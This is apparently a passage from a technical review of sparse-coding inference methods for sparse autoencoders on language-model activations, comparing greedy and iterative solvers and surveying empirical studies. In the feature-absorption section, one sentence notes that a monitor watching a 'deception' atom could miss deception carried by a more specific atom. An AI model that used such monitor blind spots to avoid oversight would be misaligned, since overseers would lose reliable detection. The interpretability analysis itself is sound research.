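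In the example, the algorithm first chooses d₁ with a coefficient of 2.5. The residual is then −0.5d₁ + d₂, and its inner products with the atoms are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The score of d₃ has dropped from 1.5 to 0.25 because subtracting 2.5d₁ removed most of the input's overlap with d₃. The second step adds d₂ with a coefficient of 0.75, which gives the code (2.5, 0.75, 0).

The algorithm has found the right support but with the wrong coefficients. When it chose d₁, it included the part of d₂ that points the same way, so the coefficient of d₁ is too large and that of d₂ is too small. Further steps correct this. The inner products are now −0.375, 0 and −0.125, so the algorithm chooses d₁ again and lowers its coefficient to 2.125, then raises that of d₂ to 0.9375. Each further pair of steps reduces the remaining errors to a quarter of their previous size. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*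 (2011) treats matching pursuit as a form of coordinate descent, which improves a solution by adjusting one coefficient at a time.

This repair depends on negative corrections. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into an autoencoder and chose the atom with the largest gᵢ, not the largest |gᵢ|. With that rule, matching pursuit stalls at (2.5, 0.75, 0) in the example, because no atom has a positive inner product with the residual. Costa and colleagues prove that each step leaves the residual orthogonal to the atom just chosen and never increases the residual's length, but neither property guarantees that an earlier coefficient is right.

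### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Pati (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, changed the algorithm so that the residual stays orthogonal to every atom chosen so far. The new version refits all the coefficients whenever it adds an atom:

1. Set r = x and start with an empty support S.
2. Compute g = Dᵀr, and add the atom with the largest |gᵢ| to S.
3. Refit the coefficients by least squares, z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx, where D_S contains only the atoms in S.
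4. Set r = x − D_S z_S.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until S has k atoms or the residual is small enough.

The algorithm picks d₁ and then d₂, as before. With both in the support, the least-squares step finds their coefficients u and v by solving u + 0.5v = 2.5 and 0.5u + v = 2. The solution is u = 2 and v = 1, so two steps recover the true code (2, 1, 0).

### Gradient pursuit

Solving a least-squares problem at every step takes time and memory. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, replace the exact solution with one step of gradient descent:

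1. Set z = 0 and r = x, and start with an empty support S.
2. Compute g = Dᵀr, and add the atom with the largest |gᵢ| to S if it is not already there.
3. Let v equal g on the atoms in S and zero elsewhere, and compute c = Dv.
4. Compute the step size a = (r·c)/(c·c).
5. Add av to z, and subtract ac from r.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the code has k atoms or the residual is small enough.

The vector v is the direction in which changing the chosen coefficients reduces the squared error fastest. It costs nothing extra, because the algorithm has already computed g to choose an atom. Moving a distance a along v changes the reconstruction by ac, so the new squared error is

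‖r − ac‖² = r·r − 2a(r·c) + a²(c·c)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = (r·c)/(c·c). The user therefore has no learning rate to tune.

In the example, gradient pursuit produces the same codes as matching pursuit, including (2.5, 0.75, 0) after two steps. Each step leaves the residual orthogonal to the atom it just adjusted, so when the support has two atoms, the next gradient step changes only the other atom's coefficient. With three or more atoms, one step usually changes several coefficients.

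A difference does appear here if we require non-negative coefficients. The usual adaptation chooses the largest gᵢ without taking absolute values, and sets any negative coefficient to zero. At the third step, it again chooses d₂, whose inner product with the residual is zero. But the update covers every atom in S, so it still lowers the coefficient of d₁ from 2.5 to 2.125. Non-negative matching pursuit could not make this correction.

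Blumensath and Davies compared the methods on random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions. When signals contained 12 atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit needed 12 steps to bring the error close to zero. Gradient pursuit needed slightly more, and matching pursuit needed nearly 100. In a harder test, they increased the number of active atoms and stopped each method once it had selected that number. Matching pursuit found the exact support in 90% of trials only when fewer than 20 atoms were active. A refinement of gradient pursuit that also takes the previous direction into account reached the same rate with up to 28 active atoms, and orthogonal matching pursuit did better still. Gradient pursuit did worse when forced to choose a new atom at every step. A large inner product with an atom already in the support is a sign that the existing coefficients still need adjusting.

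### ISTA and FISTA

The alternative to a greedy search is to minimise Q, the objective with the ℓ₁ penalty. This function is convex, so a solver cannot get trapped in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and pulling the coefficients towards zero:

1. Set z = 0, and choose L at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
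2. Compute u = z + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Dz).
3. Set each zᵢ = sign(uᵢ)·max(|uᵢ| − λ/L, 0).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until z stops changing.

Step 2 is ordinary gradient descent. Step 3, called shrinkage or soft thresholding, exactly minimises ½(zᵢ − uᵢ)² + (λ/L)|zᵢ| for each coefficient separately. When uᵢ is positive, setting the derivative to zero for positive zᵢ gives zᵢ = uᵢ − λ/L. If that value is not positive, the minimum is at zero. The same rule applies to negative uᵢ with the signs reversed.

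When codes cannot be negative, shrinkage is ReLU with an offset of −λ/L. The first iteration of ISTA from z = 0 is then a one-pass ReLU encoder with W = Dᵀ/L, and later iterations correct its output.

For the three atoms, L is 2. With λ = 0.1, the first iteration gives (1.2, 0.95, 0.7), where 0.7 is a large false coefficient for d₃. That coefficient falls to 0.51, then to 0.37, and reaches zero at the eleventh iteration. The code meanwhile approaches the minimiser of Q, about (1.93, 0.93, 0).

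The fast version, FISTA, comes from Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*. It applies the same update at a point y slightly beyond the current code, in the direction in which the code has been moving:

1. Set z₀ = 0, y₁ = 0 and t₁ = 1.
2. At iteration m, apply steps 2 and 3 of ISTA to yₘ instead of z, and call the result zₘ.
3. Compute tₘ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₘ²))/2.
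4. Set yₘ₊₁ = zₘ + ((tₘ − 1)/tₘ₊₁)(zₘ − zₘ₋₁).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until z stops changing.

In the example, FISTA removes d₃ at the sixth iteration, when its coefficient in ISTA is still 0.13. The momentum then carries the coefficient of d₁ up to 1.96 before it settles back to its final value of 1.93. *Improving "Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm"* (Liang, Luo and Schönlieb, 2018) reports that this kind of oscillation often slows FISTA in practice, and that one remedy is to restart the momentum.

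Beck and Teboulle proved bounds on how far Q can be above its minimum after m iterations. If z* is a minimiser and the algorithm starts from zero, the bounds are

- ISTA: L‖z*‖²/(2m)
- FISTA: 2L‖z*‖²/(m + 1)²

To make the guaranteed error 100 times smaller, ISTA needs 100 times as many iterations, while FISTA needs about 10 times as many. When Beck and Teboulle used both to sharpen a blurred photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective value in 100 iterations than ISTA did in 1,000.

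### How the ℓ₁ penalty shrinks coefficients

The difference between (1.93, 0.93, 0) and (2, 1, 0) comes from the objective, so more iterations will not reduce it. At the minimum of Q, every atom with a positive coefficient has an inner product of exactly λ with the residual. For coefficients u on d₁ and v on d₂, this gives u + 0.5v = 2.4 and 0.5u + v = 1.9, so u = 1.93 and v = 0.93. The third atom's inner product with the residual is only 0.07, which is below λ, so its coefficient is zero.

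Each coefficient is about 0.07 too small. If only one atom were active, its coefficient would shrink by the full λ, which is 0.1. The shrinkage is smaller here because d₁ and d₂ overlap, so lowering either coefficient leaves a residual that correlates positively with both atoms. The shrunken code has a Q of 0.293, lower than the true code's 0.300, so the solver is correct to return it.

Lowering λ reduces shrinkage but lets more noise into the code. Another option is to use the ℓ₁ solution only to choose the support and then refit the coefficients by least squares, which gives (2, 1, 0) in the example.

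Iterative hard thresholding follows the steps of ISTA but avoids shrinkage by keeping large coefficients unchanged and setting the rest to zero. In the version that keeps the k largest, the first iteration is a tied TopK encoder with its scores divided by L. However, the L0 problem is not convex, so the result can depend on where the algorithm starts.

Q is convex, so its minimum value is unique, but more than one code may reach it. If two atoms were identical, for instance, we could split a coefficient between them in any proportion without changing Q. For most dictionaries without such coincidences, Q has only one minimiser, so the starting point affects only the number of iterations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore ran FISTA both from zero and from the trained encoder's code.

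### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed the locally competitive algorithm in 2008 as a model of how neurons could compute sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe it as a continuous-time form of ISTA. Each atom has a unit with an internal state uᵢ, and the unit's output zᵢ is uᵢ after shrinkage by λ. The states change according to

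τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z

where τ sets the speed. The term Dᵀx drives each unit towards its one-pass score. The last term makes active units inhibit others in proportion to the overlap between their atoms.

In the example, the input drives the unit for d₃ towards 1.5. Once the system settles, the units for d₁ and d₂ inhibit it by 0.5 × 1.93 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 1.43. This leaves its state at 0.07, below λ, so it outputs zero. The three units output (1.93, 0.93, 0), the same code that ISTA finds. An analogue circuit could follow these equations directly, while an ordinary computer has to simulate them in small time steps, much as ISTA does.

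### Learned ISTA

Gregor and LeCun looked for a compromise between a one-pass encoder and a full solver. If h denotes shrinkage by θ, the ISTA update is

z ← h(Bx + Sz), with B = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L

Learned ISTA, or LISTA, has the same form, but B, S and θ are trained weights and the number of corrections T is fixed:

1. Compute z₀ = h(Bx).
2. For t = 1 to T, compute zₜ = h(Bx + Szₜ₋₁).
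3. Return z_T.

To train LISTA, Gregor and LeCun kept the dictionary fixed and computed a sparse code for each training input with a conventional solver. They then adjusted B, S and θ by gradient descent to bring LISTA's outputs close to those codes.

With T = 0 corrections, LISTA is a one-pass encoder. Each correction adds explaining away, in which active atoms suppress overlapping ones through S.

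On the three-atom example, LISTA with ISTA's own weights and T = 2 would stop at (1.53, 0.95, 0.37). Training can find weights that get closer to the solution in the same number of steps. Moreau and Bruna (2016) explain that this improvement is possible because ISTA and FISTA, though optimal for their general class of problems, don't use the structure of a specific dictionary or information about which inputs are common. Gregor and LeCun trained a similar network based on coordinate descent that matched the ordinary algorithm's accuracy with a tenth of the computation.

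LISTA is fast because it specialises in the training distribution. Gregor and LeCun state that they want good codes only for inputs like those in training, and that running the trained network for extra steps may not reach the optimum. LISTA therefore still has an amortisation gap, which could widen on unfamiliar inputs.

### Which mistakes each method can correct

A solver can give an atom the wrong coefficient or include an atom that should be absent. The table shows which of these mistakes each method can undo and the code it finds for x = 2d₁ + d₂.

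| Method | Code in the example | Revises earlier coefficients | Removes a wrong atom | Shrinks coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass inner products | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | No | No | No |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (2.5, 0.75, 0) | Only by choosing the atom again | Only if later corrections cancel it | No |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | (2, 1, 0) | Yes, exactly | No, but refitting can reduce it to zero | No |
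| Gradient pursuit, two steps | (2.5, 0.75, 0) | Yes, approximately | In the non-negative version, if its coefficient falls to zero | No |
| ISTA, FISTA and the locally competitive algorithm | (1.93, 0.93, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LISTA | Depends on training | Yes, in T corrections | Yes, in T corrections | Yes, if its training codes were shrunken |

In the example, the greedy methods' first two choices were right, so they never had to remove an atom. With a different dictionary, the first choice can be wrong. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular, let d₃ have an inner product of 0.6 with each, and let x = d₁ + d₂. The one-pass scores are 1, 1 and 1.2, so every greedy method starts with d₃, which is not one of the atoms that make up x.

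With k = 2, orthogonal matching pursuit returns d₃ with coefficient 0.94 and one of the true atoms with coefficient 0.44, and misses the other. A third step would add the missing atom, and the refit would then reduce the coefficient of d₃ to zero. A strict limit on L0 prevents this correction because d₃ already takes up one of the two places in the support.

For the same activation, the minimiser of Q with λ = 0.1 is about (0.86, 0.86, 0.07). It gives both true atoms large coefficients and d₃ a small one that vanishes as λ approaches zero. The greedy result is much worse for someone reading the code as a list of the concepts present, because its largest coefficient belongs to an absent concept.

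### Running on a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they multiply many activations by the same large matrix at once. A one-pass encoder suits this well because it needs only one multiplication by an n × N matrix, where n is the number of dimensions and N is the number of atoms.

ISTA and FISTA also suit GPUs, because each iteration needs only two matrix multiplications, by D and Dᵀ, and the steps are the same for every activation in a batch. But the iterations must run in sequence, and Gregor and LeCun note that FISTA may need several dozen. Running 50 iterations takes roughly as much compute as 100 encoder passes. Computing DᵀD in advance would reduce the two multiplications to one, but for a dictionary of N atoms this matrix has N² entries. That is about 268 million for 16,384 atoms, and far too many to store for 16 million.

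The number of steps in a greedy method grows with the number of active atoms. Matching pursuit needs one multiplication by Dᵀ at each step, and gradient pursuit needs a second multiplication to compute c. With 50 active atoms, gradient pursuit therefore takes about as much computation as 50 iterations of FISTA.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is the most awkward method to run in batches because each activation has its own set of chosen atoms and so its own least-squares problem. One efficient implementation stores a QR factorisation, which splits the matrix of chosen atoms into two simpler matrices. By Blumensath and Davies's formula, this takes about 415,000 extra numbers per activation for 100 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, or 415 million for a batch of 1,000 activations. Another implementation uses a Cholesky factorisation, which needs only about 5,000 extra numbers per activation but adds two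 multiplications by the dictionary at each step. Gradient pursuit stores only one extra vector of 4,096 numbers per activation.

Operation counts can be misleading on a GPU. Gregor and LeCun considered coordinate descent the fastest solver available in 2010, because it changes one well-chosen coefficient at a time and needs far fewer operations than FISTA. But each change depends on the one before and involves little arithmetic, so much of a GPU would go unused. LISTA instead uses a few large multiplications and has a fixed running time. Its matrix S has N² entries, although Gregor and LeCun suggest restricting S to a product of smaller matrices.

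The optimisation also converges at different speeds for different activations in a batch. Running until the slowest one converges wastes computation on the others, so a fixed number of iterations is often more practical. The optimisation may then stop before reaching the minimum for the slowest activations, so a comparison with the encoder would understate the objective gap on those inputs.

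## What changes when a trained encoder is replaced at inference time?

On ordinary text, a solver usually reconstructs activations better than the encoder trained with the same dictionary. The improvement was clear for early ReLU autoencoders but is smaller for newer designs, and it hasn't consistently made the codes more useful.

### Gradient pursuit on a one-layer model

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind ran an early version of this test in 2024 and published it as an informal research note. The dictionaries came from ReLU autoencoders trained with different ℓ₁ penalties on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model. To judge the dictionaries separately from the encoders, Smith discarded the encoders and ran gradient pursuit with non-negative coefficients, varying the number of atoms it could use.

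The score was loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still works when the rebuilt activation replaces the original one. If L is the model's loss at predicting the next token, then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 100% means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

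At the same L0, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more loss than the encoders did. It did very poorly when Smith gave it a random dictionary of the same size, so good reconstruction depends on the learned atoms.

### Dictionaries trained at a higher L0

The best dictionary came from an autoencoder whose encoder produced codes with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries trained at lower L0 even when gradient pursuit could use only a few atoms. Keeping the encoder and setting all but its k largest outputs to zero supported the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues independently found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak sparsity penalty and making its codes sparser afterwards is sometimes better than training with a strong penalty.

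In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Smith and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a new design, the gated encoder, which determines separately whether an atom is active and how strong it is. The version they used is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. The best ReLU dictionary again came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99. The best gated dictionary performed about as well but came from one with an L0 of only 20 to 30.

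They suggest that the L0 of 99 could be partly an artefact, because ReLU encoders give many atoms tiny coefficients that raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Far fewer than 99 atoms may account for most of the reconstruction.

An L0 that is too low can also damage a dictionary. Suppose two perpendicular features usually occur together at equal strength, and the code may use only one atom. An atom halfway between them reconstructs the pair exactly, while an atom along either feature leaves half the squared length unexplained. Training will therefore favour the halfway atom, which matches neither feature. The 2025 paper *Sparse but Wrong* argues more generally that an incorrect L0 leads an autoencoder to learn incorrect features.

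### Disagreement on weak activations

Smith also compared the coefficients that the encoder and gradient pursuit gave to a single interpretable feature, with both methods at an L0 of about 40. The coefficients were highly correlated where the feature was strongly active but barely correlated where it was weak. Gradient pursuit tended either to leave the feature out or to give it a substantial coefficient, whereas the encoder produced many values near zero. Smith inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable the two sets of activations were, but did not run a blind comparison.

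One commenter suspected that gradient pursuit was mostly relearning the encoder and got its advantage from uninterpretable adjustments at low activations. To test this, the commenter proposed setting every coefficient below some threshold, perhaps 3, to zero in both codes and checking whether the advantage disappears.

Smith was confident that it would not, and cited two comparisons. In one, the encoder chose the atoms and an optimiser only reset their coefficients. In the other, a learned rescaling corrected for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so Smith concluded that it also chose atoms better. Smith added that gradient pursuit rarely assigns small coefficients, so a threshold would remove little from its codes, and that the encoder's weak activations were more suspicious because interference could easily cause them.

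Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found further evidence that shrinkage is not the main problem. They froze the directions in a ReLU autoencoder's encoder and decoder, then learned a new scale and offset for each atom. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement that gated autoencoders achieved.

Smith's reply addresses only half of the objection. It shows that the advantage depends on choosing different atoms, but those atoms are better only in that they improve the reconstruction. An atom for an absent feature can also improve the reconstruction, as d₃ did in the first section's example. A gain in loss recovered is therefore evidence of an objective gap, but it does not measure the recovery gap. Smith also thought it was too early to say whether the method was "really" helping.

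### Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts

A year later, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2025) applied gradient pursuit to much larger models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Their "dark matter" is the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They measure it by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

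They divide this error into two parts:

1. Rebuild each activation x as x̂, and compute the error e = x − x̂.
2. Fit a single matrix B, by least squares, so that Bx predicts e as closely as possible.
3. On new activations, add Bx to x̂. The variance still unexplained is the nonlinear FVU, and the rest of the original FVU is linear error.

If an autoencoder shrank every activation by a tenth, for example, the error would be 0.1x, and B could predict it perfectly. If an encoder missed one feature only when another was also active, a single matrix could not fully predict the error, so some of it would count as nonlinear.

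Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They then looked at JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 close to 60 for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. As the dictionaries grew from about 16,000 atoms to a million, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear FVU stayed near 0.12.

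They suggest that the linear error contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, along with dense parts of the activation that no sparse code can capture, and that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder's imperfect versions of the features it has learned. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error, and its atoms were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Both kinds of error worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

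The nonlinear error may arise because the encoder chooses poor codes. To test this, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, using the same number of atoms for each token as the encoder had. The table gives the results from the curves they fitted across dictionary sizes.

| Error | Encoder | Gradient pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Total FVU, 16,384 atoms | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Total FVU, about a million atoms | 0.22 | 0.19 |
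| Total FVU, extrapolated to unlimited atoms | 0.186 | 0.136 |
| Nonlinear FVU, all sizes | 0.122 | 0.117 |

The nonlinear FVU fell by only 0.005, or about 4% of its value. The paper reports a drop in total FVU of 3 to 5% but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. On the fitted curves, the drop is about 1 percentage point for the smallest dictionary and 3 for the largest.

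Engels and colleagues call the 0.005 "encoder error", but this is narrower than the amortisation gap. With the dictionary and L0 held fixed, the whole drop in total FVU is improvement the encoder missed, including the part that B could have predicted. Most of the measured gap was therefore in the linear part of the error.

They suggest that gradient pursuit fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage, and report that the autoencoders' reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. The shorter length alone does not establish shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even when no rescaling would improve it. For example, a reconstruction that left 19% of the squared length unexplained would be 10% shorter without any shrinkage.

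Because nonlinear error drops only slightly, the encoder is unlikely to be its main cause, but the result does not rule this out. Gradient pursuit is greedy and may fail on some of the same activations as the encoder. The limit on L0 also forces every method to leave something out, and what is left out depends nonlinearly on x. Engels and colleagues attribute the remaining nonlinear error to the dictionary and the sparsity limit together, and their experiment does not separate the two.

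The activations all came from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding the first 200 tokens of each passage because those are easier for autoencoders. The results therefore describe ordinary text. An encoder could fall much further behind a solver on unusual inputs without affecting these averages.

### Why one study found a clear gain and the other a slight one

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

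| | Lewis Smith | Engels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
| Autoencoder | ReLU with an ℓ₁ penalty | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
| Measure | Loss recovered | Total and nonlinear FVU |
| Baseline | Encoders, each with its own dictionary | The encoder for the same dictionary, with L0 matched for every token |
| Gain from gradient pursuit | Significant | Small in total FVU, very slight in nonlinear FVU |

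Loss recovered and FVU are on different scales, and loss recovered isn't comparable between places in a model. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report results for two ReLU autoencoders at layer 13 of Gemma 7B, both with an L0 of about 29. The one that rebuilt the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, recovered 98.7% of the loss, even though it raised the model's loss by 0.36. The other rebuilt the output of a single component of the layer and raised the loss by only 0.02, but it recovered just 61.2%. Loss recovered is measured against replacing the activations with zeros, which is so destructive in the residual stream that almost any reconstruction scores well.

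Smith's best gradient pursuit results all used the same dictionary, trained at an L0 of 99, while each encoder result came from a different dictionary. The difference between the two curves therefore reflects both better inference and a better dictionary, whereas Engels and colleagues changed only the inference.

The type of autoencoder probably explains much of the remaining difference. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on the same one-layer model, using loss recovered as the measure for both, and gradient pursuit improved on the gated encoder by much less than on the ReLU encoder. Matching L0 also puts a ReLU encoder at a disadvantage, because its many tiny coefficients count towards L0, a problem that JumpReLU encoders avoid. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size, which may also contribute.

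### What remains with TopK encoders

TopK encoders have no ℓ₁ penalty to shrink their coefficients, but their coefficients are still suboptimal. Gao and colleagues kept the atoms each encoder had selected and optimised only the coefficients, which had to stay positive. In ReLU autoencoders, the coefficients rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and not biased in either direction. Reconstruction error and next-token prediction still improved noticeably for both. Because the atoms were fixed, the full objective gap could be larger than this test shows.

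In a second experiment, the gap depended on how many atoms the code could use. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with one value of k, the number of active atoms, and then changed it. Raising k slightly above the training value reduced the error, but raising it further increased the error substantially. This increase must come from the encoder, which had specialised in one level of sparsity. Any code allowed under a lower limit is also allowed under a higher one, so the best possible error for a fixed dictionary cannot rise with k. Training on two values of k at once largely fixed the problem, but made results at the original k slightly worse.

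Better reconstructions have had mixed effects on practical uses of the codes. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with the aim of finding the best code for each. They tested this by applying ISTA to trained dictionaries, and Vafaii and colleagues summarise the results:

- **BatchTopK autoencoders**, which share an allowance of active atoms across a batch of activations, rebuilt activations better when ISTA refined their codes. The scores of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the codes, hardly changed.
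- **TopK autoencoders for Gemma** showed more feature splitting, in which several atoms divide up one concept, when ISTA replaced the encoder entirely.
- **Standard autoencoders for Pythia**, a family of small open models, had more atoms that never became active.

Counting inactive atoms cannot show whether their increase is a loss. An encoder can activate an atom through interference alone, and a solver that accounts for the interference would stop using that atom. But the atom might also represent a real feature that the solver now misses.

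Sun and colleagues did find that, on Pythia-160M, probes for particular concepts became more selective and changing the model's behaviour through individual atoms generally worked better, whether ISTA refined the encoder's codes or replaced the encoder. A solver can therefore make a trained dictionary more useful on ordinary text, but the solver's reconstruction error does not predict when it will.

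## Does training with stronger inference find truer features?

Replacing an encoder after training doesn't change the dictionary, whose atoms were shaped by the original encoder's mistakes. Researchers have therefore also trained dictionaries with stronger inference from the start. Autoencoders that use matching pursuit reconstruct activations better than one-pass encoders, but on a language model their features were less useful. A method from October 2026 finds better features, although it changes both how the dictionary learns and how inference works.

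### The argument for a simple encoder

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic argued that an encoder can be too strong. A language model almost certainly doesn't run an iterative solver on its own activations, so such a solver might extract features that the model cannot read. A one-pass encoder is less likely to do this because it resembles a single layer of the model.

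O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations themselves result from many rounds of computation. They add that researchers can use a stronger encoder and still keep the simple linear decoder, which they need to steer a model by adding an atom to its activations.

The reply concerns how activations arise, but Bricken and colleagues were asking how the rest of the model reads them. Even if a feature takes twenty layers to compute, the next layer may still have to read it in one step, unless the model spreads the reading over several layers.

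If Bricken and colleagues are right, stronger inference should find features that look meaningful but have little effect when researchers change them inside the model. If O'Neill and colleagues are right, the features should be easier to interpret than those found with weaker inference and should work at least as well in such interventions. Stronger inference could also find directions that match no feature and only help to rebuild the activation, a failure that neither group discusses.

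### Three encoders on GPT-2

On synthetic data, stronger encoders learned better dictionaries. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding and an MLP encoder both learned atoms that matched the true ones about 10% better than a standard autoencoder's did. Sparse coding also produced more accurate codes in nearly every setting they tested, and its advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. However, the features were independent of one another and the same number were active in every example, so the task was simpler than learning features from real language.

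They then trained three autoencoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each had 16,896 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations. One used a standard ReLU encoder, one used an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and one used the locally competitive algorithm with 100 inference steps per batch.

To score interpretability, they picked 500 features at random from each autoencoder. For each feature, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output tokens it most promoted or suppressed, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples that were identified.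 A perfect score is 1.

| Encoder | Normalised reconstruction error | L0 | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | 19 | None | About 0.6 |

These scores count against the fear that stronger encoders learn uninterpretable features, since neither alternative scored worse than the standard encoder. But they give little support to per-input inference. The MLP scored highest, and it still computes its code in one pass. The only per-input method tied with the standard encoder and reconstructed activations less accurately.

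O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the locally competitive algorithm for an experiment of this size, and that its lower score probably reflects poor training. None of the algorithm's coefficients were exactly zero, so its L0 of 19 counts only those above 0.00001. The researchers have no explanation for the MLP's advantage. They also warn that a feature's strong activations may be misleading if it behaves differently when weakly active.

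The significance test also has a problem. The paper reports a value of 1,856 for the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, which measures how far groups of scores differ. Three groups of 500 scores cannot give a value above 1,499, so the test must have used something other than one score per feature.

A high F1 means a short description predicts when a feature activates. GPT-2 might still not use the feature, so the experiment leaves Bricken and colleagues' argument largely untested.

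### The case for matching pursuit autoencoders

Costa and colleagues built autoencoders with no separate encoder. These autoencoders encode each activation by running matching pursuit on the current dictionary, and training adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

The main argument for this design is that it can separate features that overlap because their meanings are related. The atoms for two dog breeds, for example, may share much of their direction. Suppose that their inner product is 0.64 and that only the first breed is present, at strength 1. A tied one-pass encoder gives the breeds scores of 1 and 0.64, and the second score alone doesn't distinguish an absent breed from a moderately active one. Matching pursuit subtracts the first atom's contribution, which leaves nothing for the second atom to account for. From experiments on handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues concluded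 that one-pass autoencoders implicitly rely on atoms being nearly orthogonal, which makes correlated features hard for them to extract.

Another benefit, according to Vafaii and colleagues, is that users can choose a different level of sparsity after training. The TopK encoders that Gao and colleagues tested got much worse when k rose far above its training value. A matching pursuit autoencoder doesn't have this problem, because an extra step never increases its error.

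### Feature absorption

Better inference also does not remove the incentive for feature absorption, which arises when features form a hierarchy. In absorption, the atom for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that contain the feature, because a more specific atom already includes the general feature's direction.

Let the perpendicular unit vectors p and c be the directions for "animal" and "dog", so that the activation for every dog is p + c. A dictionary containing p and c needs two atoms to reconstruct this activation, while one containing p and a = (p + c)/√2 needs only a, which leaves room in the code for another atom. Training with a limit on L0 therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" atom is inactive whenever the animal is a dog. Similarly, a monitor that watches a "deception" atom could miss a kind of deception that has its own atom.

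A one-pass encoder has to learn this behaviour. If its row for "animal" were p, that atom would still score 1 on a dog, so training has to change the row to p − c, which scores 0 on dogs and 1 on other animals. Matching pursuit gets the same result without having to learn it. It picks atom a first, because a has the highest score, √2, and subtracting a leaves nothing for "animal". The explaining away that separates two breeds of dog therefore also makes absorption easier.

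### Matching pursuit on Gemma-2-2B

In December 2025, David Chanin tested matching pursuit autoencoders with about 32,000 atoms, trained on activations from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B for 300 million tokens. Chanin compared them with BatchTopK autoencoders and with Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation alone, so the earliest atoms tend to hold general features. The autoencoders were compared at equal L0, once at about 85 and once at about 265.

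Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed activations best every time, and the Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed them worst. But every matching pursuit autoencoder scored clearly below the one-pass autoencoders in sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few coefficients of the code (here, either 1 or 16). Matching pursuit also showed much more feature absorption, and the Matryoshka autoencoders showed the least.

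Training took about 24 hours on one GPU, versus about 2 for a one-pass autoencoder, because each step of matching pursuit takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. A version with a fixed number of steps trained more than three times faster than the others and reconstructed activations slightly better. Chanin found the method exciting for research on new designs but advised against using it as the first choice for interpreting models. Chanin did not examine which features the autoencoders had learned, and said the analysis was not rigorous.

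Matching pursuit can also build a dictionary without gradient training. In 2025, Patrick Leask, Neel Nanda and Noura Al Moubayed proposed inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). It goes through a collection of activations and stores one as a new atom whenever matching pursuit cannot rebuild it well enough from the atoms already stored. This takes a small fraction of the time needed to train an autoencoder. But an activation is usually a sum of many features, and ITDA has no training step to move a stored atom towards just one of them.

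### A benchmark with known features

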